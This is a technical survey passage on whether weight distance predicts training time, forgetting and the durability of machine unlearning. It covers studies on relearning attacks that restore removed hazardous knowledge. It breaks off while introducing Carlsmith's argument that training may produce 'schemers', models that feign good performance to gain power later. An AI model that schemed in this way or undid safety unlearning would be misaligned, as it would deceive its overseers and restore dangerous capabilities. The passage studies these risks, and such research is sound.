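Zancato and colleagues use a different substitute for a training run. They linearize a pretrained network around its starting weights and predict how its outputs on the training data will change, without predicting the weights. This takes much less computation when a network has millions of weights but only a few hundred training examples. With squared error and small steps, the error divides into independent components, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. They get these rates from the Jacobian at the start, so they can calculate the whole loss curve before training. For cross-entropy, which has no such formula, they solve the equations numerically, adding a noise term for stochastic gradient descent.

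They wanted to predict how many steps fine-tuning takes to bring the loss within a given margin of its final value. They took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on samples from seven image datasets, typically using five classes and 150 images for up to 150 steps. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within 13% of the true number of steps for full-batch gradient descent and within 20% for stochastic gradient descent. Making the prediction took 30 to 45 times less computation than training.

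The errors were larger with larger step sizes and larger datasets, both of which weaken the linear approximation. They were also larger for a dataset of surface textures, probably because recognizing textures requires the network to change its features more than recognizing objects does. For the narrowest margins, the method tended to overestimate the training time, because the real network reduced its loss faster than the linearized one.

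The supplement to *Predicting Training Time Without Training* reports that the linearized model's relative error is much smaller for the outputs than for the weights throughout a run. Zancato and colleagues suggest that this is why their training-time predictions work even though the real and linearized weights can follow substantially different paths.

Part of that advantage is built into the comparison. If a network and its linearized version both fit the training data, their outputs on that data must end close to the correct answers, even if their weights end far apart. Their outputs on new inputs can still differ. Training time is also easier to predict because it is defined by progress towards each curve's own final loss, so the prediction can be right even when the two curves level off at different values. The experiments measured only loss and error on the training data, so they support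 using linearization to predict how quickly a model will learn its examples, but not how it will behave on other inputs.

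## Predicting what a fine-tuned model forgets

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, because the training changes weights that the old skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions may find that it writes worse code. If the distance the weights moved predicted how much the model forgot, the developer could check that one number instead of testing every old skill.

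### Penalizing movement of the weights

One family of remedies assumes such a link and adds a penalty that keeps the weights near their old values. A plain proximal term treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes movement more for the weights that matter most to the old task. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, give its formula:

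L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ_A is the vector of weights after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i, which estimates how sensitive the model's old-task predictions are to that weight.

When the linear model with weights (1, 2) must learn to output 5 for the input (1, 1), the nearest solution is (2, 3), which raises its output for the old input (0, 1) from 2 to 3. That output doesn't depend on the first weight, so elastic weight consolidation doesn't penalize changes to it and ends at (3, 2). This solution is farther from the original weights, at a distance of 2 instead of 1.4, but it leaves the old output unchanged.

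Another option is to penalize changes in the model's outputs directly. Benjamin and colleagues stored 1,024 old examples along with the model's outputs on them, and penalized any change in those outputs during later training. They trained one network on eight versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently, and tracked its accuracy on the first. The output penalty preserved more accuracy than elastic weight consolidation or retraining on the same stored examples, but less than synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty that measures each weight's importance by how much it helped to lower the loss.

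### Why weight distance and behaviour come apart

A single ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v outputs v × max(0, ux). For positive inputs, only the product uv matters. Moving the weights (u, v) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 and changes no output, while moving them to (1, 0) instead covers a distance of 1 and makes every output zero.

Importance weighting fixes only part of this problem. For the input 1, both weights at (1, 1) have an importance of 1, so the weighted squared distance is about 82 for the harmless move and 1 for the destructive one. The formula assumes constant sensitivities and doesn't account for how a change in u can compensate for a change in v. It does correct for the scale of the starting weights. From (10, 0.1), a move of only 0.1 reduces v to zero, but v has an importance of 100 there, so the weighted squared distance is again 1.

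Reordering hidden units also changes the weights without changing the function. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives the example of reordering the filters in an image network.

Because of these symmetries, no formula can convert weight distance into a change in behaviour for every pair of models. The symmetries matter less for two points on the same training run, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so it cannot go from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). But large steps, noise, weight decay and Adam can all change u² − v².

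Benjamin and colleagues measured how far the weights moved and how much the outputs changed while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Distance from the starting weights rose together with the change in outputs, although the ratio between them shifted during training. Between successive passes through the data, however, the change in weights and the change in outputs were negatively correlated for most of the run. A given movement of the weights generally changed the outputs more early in training than later.

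### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor* (released September 2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the rest. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

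"RL's Razor" fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. It also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, it tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, following instructions and programming. It tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

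Each method's results depend on its settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old skills, most severely in mathematics. In supervised runs on the chemistry questions, the trade-off was the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

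The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so the model was also trained to imitate an unfamiliar way of answering. To find out why GRPO and supervised fine-tuning differed, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more algorithms on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on both correct and incorrect answers from other models and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, not from training on incorrect ones.

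### Which measurement predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. This required many more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST. The model is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, any even digit is correct, so many different ways of answering are fully correct, as with most questions to a language model.

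They trained a small network on 500 images from ParityMNIST and 500 from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Varying the learning rate, schedule and stopping point produced about 500 models for each method.

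The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's, measured on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y. This is forward KL, which is large when the fine-tuned model gives very low probability to answers that the original often gave. Reverse KL swaps the two models. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each measurement explains.

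| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

(The spectral norm is the most that a change in a weight matrix can stretch any input.)

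Two measures of weight change each account for more than half of the variation in forgetting. Forward KL predicts forgetting much better, and models from different training methods fall on the same curve when forgetting is plotted against it. The choice of output measure matters, because the L2 distance between outputs did no better than the best weight measures.

The table covers only the small network and omits plain Euclidean distance, the measure used in the nearest-minimum claim. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for forward KL but none for weight change, so it is unknown how much better KL predicts forgetting in those models.

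KL divergence and forgetting could be correlated because both grow as training continues. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated which correct labels would keep the KL divergence as small as possible and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network trained on these labels forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the table, because they changed the KL divergence deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

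### Sparse updates and rounding

Another explanation, which Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% typically for supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

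According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, Adam would need about 13 steps in the same direction to change the stored weight, and only if the software accumulates those steps in a more precise copy. Reinforcement learning usually needs smaller learning rates than supervised fine-tuning to remain stable, so rounding removes more of its changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms this effect of rounding for a model with 30 billion parameters under five kinds of reinforcement learning. The sparsity appeared when the software converted the weights to bfloat16, not in the 32-bit updates.

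The number of changed weights therefore depends partly on numerical precision and the learning rate, so a developer who compares two runs by this measure should use the same precision for both.

### A nearest-solution theorem for outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning keeps the KL divergence small. It concerns policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. A policy is a model's probability distribution over answers. Let Π be the policies that the model can represent and P* the policies that are always correct. Under certain conditions, training converges to

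π† = the policy in both P* and Π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is a nearest-minimum claim with outputs in place of weights and KL divergence in place of Euclidean distance.

The proof treats each update as two steps. The first step samples answers from the current policy and discards the wrong ones. The remaining answers have a distribution q, which keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers and has the smallest reverse KL from the current policy of any distribution that is always correct. The second step moves the policy towards q, which is the direction of the policy gradient. If the model fits q as well as it can each time, repeating these two steps leads to π†.

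Suppose the original model gives four answers with probabilities of 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, and only the first two are correct. The nearest always-correct policy gives those two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and its reverse KL from the original model is 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning on the second answer alone leads to a reverse KL of 2.30. If the theorem applied exactly, a forecaster could predict the outcome of reinforcement learning without training, by sampling answers from the original model and discarding the wrong ones.

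### How well the assumptions fit a neural network

The theorem in the main text requires Π to be convex, so that any mixture of two available policies is also available. The detailed version in the appendix instead requires an exponential family, in which the logarithms of the probabilities can be averaged. A neural network generally satisfies neither condition. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this for the second condition and note that it may prevent exact convergence to π†.

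The detailed version also assumes that every available policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, and that some available policy is always correct. These assumptions contradict each other unless every answer is correct. A reasonable fix is to let training approach π† without reaching it.

The assumption that the model fits q at every update is more serious, because a real update takes only one small step towards q. In the four-answer example, suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer, which the standard softmax formula converts into probabilities. Each correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows. With infinitely small steps, the first two answers have probabilities of about 84% and 6% when the model is 90% correct, and the first eventually approaches 100%, whereas the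 forecast was 80% and 20%. The theorem allows imperfect fitting if the errors have a finite sum, but here they shrink only in proportion to 1/t, so their sum is infinite.

An update that raised every correct answer's score equally would reach the forecast solution. That update is a form of mirror descent with KL as its divergence. Plain policy gradient uses a different geometry, so it misses the solution nearest in KL.

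Policy gradient still stays fairly close. At 90% accuracy, its forward KL in the example is 0.56, compared with 0.51 for the nearest policy and about 1.4 for supervised training on the second answer. The theorem therefore helps explain why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does, but it is less reliable for predicting exactly which answers the model will give.

A training run may also stop long before it converges. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an earlier result showing that policy gradient can stay near a worse policy for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best answer's initial probability.

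The theorem minimizes reverse KL, but the best predictor of forgetting is forward KL. Forward KL is infinite for any always-correct policy if the original model ever gave a wrong answer. For a fixed accuracy below 100%, however, the same policy is nearest under both measures. This follows from a decomposition in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which separates the KL divergence into a part that depends on the overall success rate and a part that depends on changes in proportion among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. Fixing the accuracy fixes the first part, and keeping both sets of proportions the same makes the second part zero.

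Supervised fine-tuning has no comparable bias toward the original policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new way of answering, with adjustable weights. If the training data contain only the new way, the loss is lowest when the old way has zero weight, whatever its starting weight.

### Replications and disputes

The main comparison has held up in other experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, which again suggests that the benefit comes from training on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning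 also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of every pass through the data. In *GFT* (2026), a study of a small mathematics model, supervised fine-tuning again caused the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting.

The evidence that KL predicts the amount of forgetting is weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with the KL divergence followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

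| Training | Instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, model's own correct answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Supervised, a larger model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Within each column, GRPO has the smallest KL divergence and the smallest drop. But in two of the three columns, the supervised method with the larger KL caused less forgetting. KL predicts forgetting even less reliably across tasks. GRPO on the puzzles had almost 12 times the KL of supervised training on general knowledge with the model's own answers, but its drop was only 0.9 points, compared with 14.

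This can happen because forgetting depends on outputs for old inputs, while the predictor uses outputs for new ones. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has learned the old task's true probabilities, the later rise in its cross-entropy loss on that task exactly equals the forward KL measured on the same task. The link between KL and forgetting is therefore nearly true by definition when both are measured on the old task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related limit on the loss of reward, and warns that controlling KL on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

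Like weight distance, output change on the new task gives the wrong ranking of forgetting for two training runs of the linear model with weights (1, 2). Training it to output 5 for (1, 0) changes the new-task output by 4 and leaves the old skill intact, while training it to output 5 for (1, 1) changes the new-task output by only 2 but damages the old skill.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction on models that learned from invented news stories or biomedical documents. The correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to 0.54. Each correlation comes from only six models and would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the results neither confirm nor refute the link.

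The paper's tests of a KL penalty are more informative. Training Qwen 2.5 3B on the news stories cut its score on a mathematics benchmark from 37 to 24 without the penalty, but only to 36 with it. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 50 to 24 without the penalty and to 28 with it. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that GRPO's standard KL penalty has only a modest effect. If KL on the new task controlled forgetting in every setting, these penalties should help more consistently.

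Some evidence also supports weight distance as a predictor of forgetting. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to all the weights and combine the ones that work. After 500 steps on arithmetic puzzles, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. With evolution strategies, accuracy on an older task fell by roughly 10% from its best level and kept falling after performance on the puzzles had stopped improving, while with GRPO it stayed stable. A gap in distance that large may be a useful warning of forgetting. But the forgetting experiment covers only one model and one older task, and it doesn't show that distance caused the forgetting, because evolution strategies also differ from GRPO in other ways.

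Measurements of a model's internals may explain some of the forgetting that KL doesn't predict. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on science questions damages circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

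A developer may also be able to predict which skills are at risk without measuring any distance. The context-distillation study compared each model with its version from before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The skills that had improved most in post-training tended to decline most in later fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Each correlation is based on only seven benchmarks. A developer with access to the earlier version could make this comparison before fine-tuning begins, whereas KL divergence can be measured only after training has changed the model.

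## Predicting whether unlearning will last

In machine unlearning, a developer tries to remove something from a trained model, such as a customer's private data or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, but this takes too much computation for a large model. Developers usually adjust the existing model instead, for instance by training it to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

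Unlearning often doesn't last. A little further training, sometimes on unrelated data, can bring back what the developer removed. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite an evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the removed knowledge returned. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further. Developers would therefore like to predict before release whether the removal will last, and one proposed predictor is how far the weights have moved from their original values.

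### Removed examples that come back

Siddiqui and colleagues studied the problem in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could measure how well a network that never saw the forget set would do on it. In the main experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it unlearn 500 aeroplane photographs. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognize typical aeroplane photographs it never trained on.

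After unlearning by several standard methods, the networks classified about 50% of the removed photographs correctly, about the same as the retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all of these networks further on the retain set, which contained none of the removed photographs. The unlearned networks' accuracy on those photographs rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50%. The unlearned networks must therefore have kept information about the photographs in their weights.

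A simple privacy test did not reveal this. The test uses a network's loss on an example to predict whether the example was in the training data. SCRUB is a method that trains the network to depart from its old outputs on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, where guessing would score 50%, but SCRUB was among the methods whose removed photographs came back.

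### The argument for distance

The original weights fit the retain set, so they are one solution that later training on that set could find. If training tends to end near its starting point, an unlearned model close to the original weights may return to them, whereas one far away should reach a different solution.

The first step is plausible for short fine-tuning runs with small steps. The second is doubtful, because the original model is usually not the nearest solution to the unlearned one. In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much of the unlearning a later run reverses. Suppose the retain set is the input (1, 2) with target 5, the forget set is the input (1, 0) with target 3, and the original weights are (3, 1), which fit both. Consider two ways of lowering the output for (1, 0) from 3 to 1:

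| Weights after unlearning | Distance from original | Weights after further training on the retain set | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (1, −3) | 4.47 | (3, 1) | 3 |

The second model moved twice as far as the first but returned all the way, because it had moved along the retained input, the only direction in which training on that input can move the weights. The first had moved at right angles to the retained input, so later training could not reverse any of the change. In general, training on the retain set reverses the part of the unlearning movement that is a combination of the retained inputs and leaves the rest. The original model is therefore the solution nearest to the unlearned model only if the whole movement is a combination of the retained inputs. Doubling the movement in a given direction doubles both parts, so training reverses the same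 fraction of it.

A developer would notice that the second model is broken, because it outputs −5 for the retained input. The unlearned image classifiers still worked well on other images, which makes their recovery harder to explain. If a model already fits the retain set exactly, the nearest solution is the model itself, so under the strict nearest-minimum claim no forgotten knowledge should return at any distance. One likely reason the classifiers moved anyway is that training with cross-entropy loss never stops changing the weights.

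With a loss of this kind, very long training may not lead back to the original weights either. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares linear classifiers before and after the removal of one of m training examples. The original weights are a weighted sum of all m examples, while a maximum-margin solution for the remaining data is a weighted sum of only m − 1. Under certain assumptions about the data, the paper proves that these two weight vectors point in different directions. But it only guarantees that their cosine similarity is below 1 by an amount of order 1/m, so with thousands of examples they could be almost parallel.

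The last step of the argument, that other solutions lack the removed knowledge, can also fail, because a network may recognize the removed photographs at many different parameter settings. Siddiqui and colleagues report distances between the original and unlearned weights, which don't show whether the weights also returned when the accuracy recovered.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Distance could still predict durability even if this explanation is wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods and found that methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted recovery better. SCRUB and two other vulnerable methods moved the weights very little. Training on the retain set with weight decay moved them farther and gave more lasting results.

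They then designed two methods to increase the distance from the original weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg adds a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights during training on the retain set.

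The table shows results for Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The first two columns give the percentage of removed photographs that each network classified correctly, before and after further training on the retain set. The last column gives each network's accuracy on new photographs after that training.

| Method | Removed photographs, before | Removed photographs, after | New photographs |
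|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 67.5 | 63.5 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 84.3 |

The two distance-increasing methods ended much closer to the retrained network than SCRUB did, but lost about two percentage points of accuracy on new photographs. Weight Dist Reg had removed little before the further training began, though, so its result isn't an example of successful unlearning that lasted.

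Weight Distortion also worked quickly. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the retain set left accuracy on the removed photographs at 43.5%, and further training raised it to only 61.1%. One pass with weight decay removed nothing. Weight decay took 100 passes to lower the accuracy to 41.8%, and it then recovered to 66.1%. The weight-decay network was then more accurate on new photographs, at 92.8% against 90.1% for Weight Distortion. The most durable methods generally had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so some of the apparent benefit of distance may come from general damage to the network.

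The direction of the noise could also explain part of its success. In a linear approximation of the network, training on 49,500 retained images with 10 outputs each can move the weights in at most 495,000 independent directions out of 11 million, so it could reverse only about 5% of the squared distance that random noise covers. Noise may last because it moves the weights mostly in directions that training on the retained images doesn't affect. If so, a much smaller movement in those directions would last equally well.

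Methods that increase distance can also fail. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied Weight Dist Reg to a larger network, ResNet-34, with the same settings, its unlearning of the photographs did not last. They suspect the settings were wrong for that network.

### Linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested whether a ridge separates the original and unlearned models. Two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ have linear mode connectivity if, for every t between 0 and 1,

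L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

The left side is the loss at a point on the straight line between the models, and the right side is the corresponding average of their losses. If the loss rises above this average, there is a barrier. For a model that outputs uv and should output 1, the settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but their midpoint (0, 0) outputs 0, so a barrier separates them.

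A barrier should make unlearning more durable because training with small steps can't climb over it, although it may go around it. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original network and the one retrained from scratch, even though both started from the same random weights. They also found barriers for some of the more durable unlearning methods but none for SCRUB.

To test the idea further, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a network to have a high loss halfway between its weights and the original ones. This created a larger barrier than the other methods did but moved the weights less than Weight Distortion, and the network's knowledge of the removed CIFAR-10 photographs was easier to recover. Unlearning with the same method was much more durable on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They conclude that distance predicts durability more reliably than the size of the barrier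 does.

In language models, barriers have so far been almost no help in predicting whether unlearning will last. Chen and colleagues measured barriers for 46 unlearned versions of a small Llama model, and 42 had none, including those made by the most durable method they tested. Linear regression shows why barriers can fail to predict durability. Its loss is convex, so it never has barriers, but unlearning can still be permanent or completely reversible.

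Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. For much of the way, the model behaved much like the original, and strong forgetting began only past a threshold. Word-for-word memory of the removed text faded first, and knowledge of its content later. If the threshold is 90% of the way along a line of length 100, later training could restore the knowledge by moving the model back only 10 units. The distance to the original model would then greatly overstate how far that training has to move it.

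Cheng and Amiri also connected pairs of unlearned models by curves. Along one such curve, measures of forgetting hardly changed, but a measure of how much the model reveals about its training data varied between −100 and 100. Two models in the same valley can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect the removed data. Averaging several models from a curve made unlearning more resistant to later training on Wikipedia text. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to a smoother loss around the averaged model. Distance from the original model doesn't measure that smoothness.

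### Distance in language models

Chen and colleagues compared distance with a score that depends on which weights moved. They took Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters that had learned invented personal profiles, and used five methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the profiles. This produced 30 unlearned models, not counting ones that had stopped working. They then trained each model further on both removed and retained profiles and measured how much knowledge returned.

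The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the amount recovered. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher value of the predictor always went with less recovery.

| Models | Distance | Score of which weights moved |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 not made by Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| 3-billion-parameter models only | −0.17 | −0.72 |

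Distance predicted recovery weakly across all 30 models, and hardly at all without the models produced by Chen and colleagues' own method. Without those models, the correlation for the larger Llama was +0.13, when it was expected to be negative.

The averages for the larger Llama show how distance fails to predict whether unlearning will last. Knowledge here means extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of a removed answer to complete the rest. NPO trains the model to avoid the removed answers, and RMU scrambles its internal activity on the removed text. Selective pruning zeroes the neurons that matter more for removed text than for retained text. Forget-Retain Pruning, Chen and colleagues' method, chooses individual weights instead.

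| Model | Distance from original | Knowledge before further training | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the removed profiles | 5.0 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.187 | 0.443 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 182 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Selective pruning moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did, but more knowledge returned after pruning than after NPO. The model trained without the removed profiles regained the least, although its distance from the original was only 5.0. That distance is probably small because both models started from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in their fine-tuning. A model can therefore be close to the original and still lack the knowledge, so a developer who tested by distance would reject the best model in the table.

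Chen and colleagues also compared the two pruning methods on the smaller Llama at nearly the same distance, about 121. Extraction strength rose by 0.144 for selective pruning and 0.049 for Forget-Retain Pruning. This is good evidence that distance didn't cause the difference, but the more durable Forget-Retain model was also worse at other tasks, with a utility score of 0.37 against 0.50.

### Scoring which weights moved

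Chen and colleagues call their score the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap. It starts from two measures of the importance of each weight W, one for the removed text and one for the retained text:

F = |W| × xᶠ/xʳ and R = |W| × xʳ/xᶠ

Here xᶠ and xʳ are the typical sizes of the signal that the weight receives when the model reads removed and retained text. If D is the list of squared weight changes, the score is

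cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two lists. The score is high when unlearning changed the weights that matter mainly for the removed text.

For example, suppose two weights have the same size, and the first receives a signal of 4 from removed text and 1 from retained text, while the second receives the reverse. Whatever the size of the change, the score is about 0.94 if only the first weight changes, −0.94 if only the second changes, and 0 if both change equally.

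The score should predict durability because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal that weight receives. If a weight receives no signal from the retained text, training on that text can't move it back. The same reasoning applies in linear regression. The reasoning is weaker when the later training includes removed text, which sends signals to those weights again, but the correlations above were measured in that harder case.

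Random changes show why the second term is necessary. Chen and colleagues added noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving it a distance of 404, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The noise lowered its accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on retained data lowered it to 53.5%. The noise had removed almost nothing that could return, yet the distance and the lack of recovery each made the unlearning look durable. Forget-Retain Pruning moved the model a similar distance, 443, but lowered its accuracy to 42.9%. With scores multiplied by 100, the noise scored 0.39 and the pruning 9.20. The first term alone would have scored the noise higher, at 38 against 22.

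Severe damage can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 3% of weights in certain layers of the smaller Llama, the model ended up at a distance of 236 from the original and regained almost no knowledge, but it became useless for everything else.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score ranks dense updates poorly. Dense updates, such as those from NPO and RMU, change nearly all the weights a little, and all score close to zero. With 5% of the profiles removed from the smaller Llama, RMU scored 0.006 and NPO 0.003 (again multiplied by 100), but RMU's extraction strength rose by 0.63 and NPO's by 0.24. The high overall correlation probably comes largely from separating pruning from dense training. The score would be of little use to a developer choosing between two dense methods.

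The score takes about 25 seconds to compute for the smaller Llama, while the shortest relearning test takes about half an hour. For a model of that size, running the test is practical and shows more directly whether unlearning will last.

### Which changes later training reverses first

Even a durable method may only slow recovery. When Chen and colleagues trained on removed and retained profiles together for ten passes, extraction strength reached 0.999 after RMU, 0.82 after NPO and 0.75 after Forget-Retain Pruning. It also rose to 0.37 in the model that had never seen the removed profiles before this training.

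Xiao and colleagues attribute the speed of recovery to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's internal activations. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary most in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and later training often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

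They derive an approximate formula for the fraction that later training reverses along a direction with variance σ²:

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here T is the number of steps and c is a constant. The same pattern appears in early stopping on a quadratic loss, where training converges fastest along steep directions. When training has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The size of the original change doesn't appear in the formula, so moving farther in a dominant direction wouldn't lower the fraction that returns. The derivation uses a linear approximation of the network and assumes that later training data have the same dominant directions as the removed data.

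Xiao and colleagues used this result to design a method that leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. To check whether the choice of directions mattered, they compared leaving out the top 32 directions with leaving out 32 middle or 32 random ones. They then trained each model on part of the removed cybersecurity material and tested it on the rest.

| Directions left out | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after further training |
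|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Middle | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Random | 19.9% | 37.6% |

Leaving out the top directions gave the lowest final accuracy, which supports the explanation. The difference in recovery is smaller than it looks, because the other two models started below 25%, the score expected from guessing on these four-option questions, and part of their gain was a return to that level. The final scores differ by five or six percentage points, and all three models did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

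## Predicting which goals training will produce

Some predictions about the goals of future AI systems also use distance. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. One argument for expecting schemers is that, of all the models that earn full reward, a schemer may be the nearest to the one training has produced so far.

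### The nearest max-reward goal

A model is situationally aware when it understands the process that is training it. A max-reward goal is one that, if the model pursues it during training, earns about as much reward as the model's abilities allow. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, the part of his report about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Carlsmith sets out three premises:

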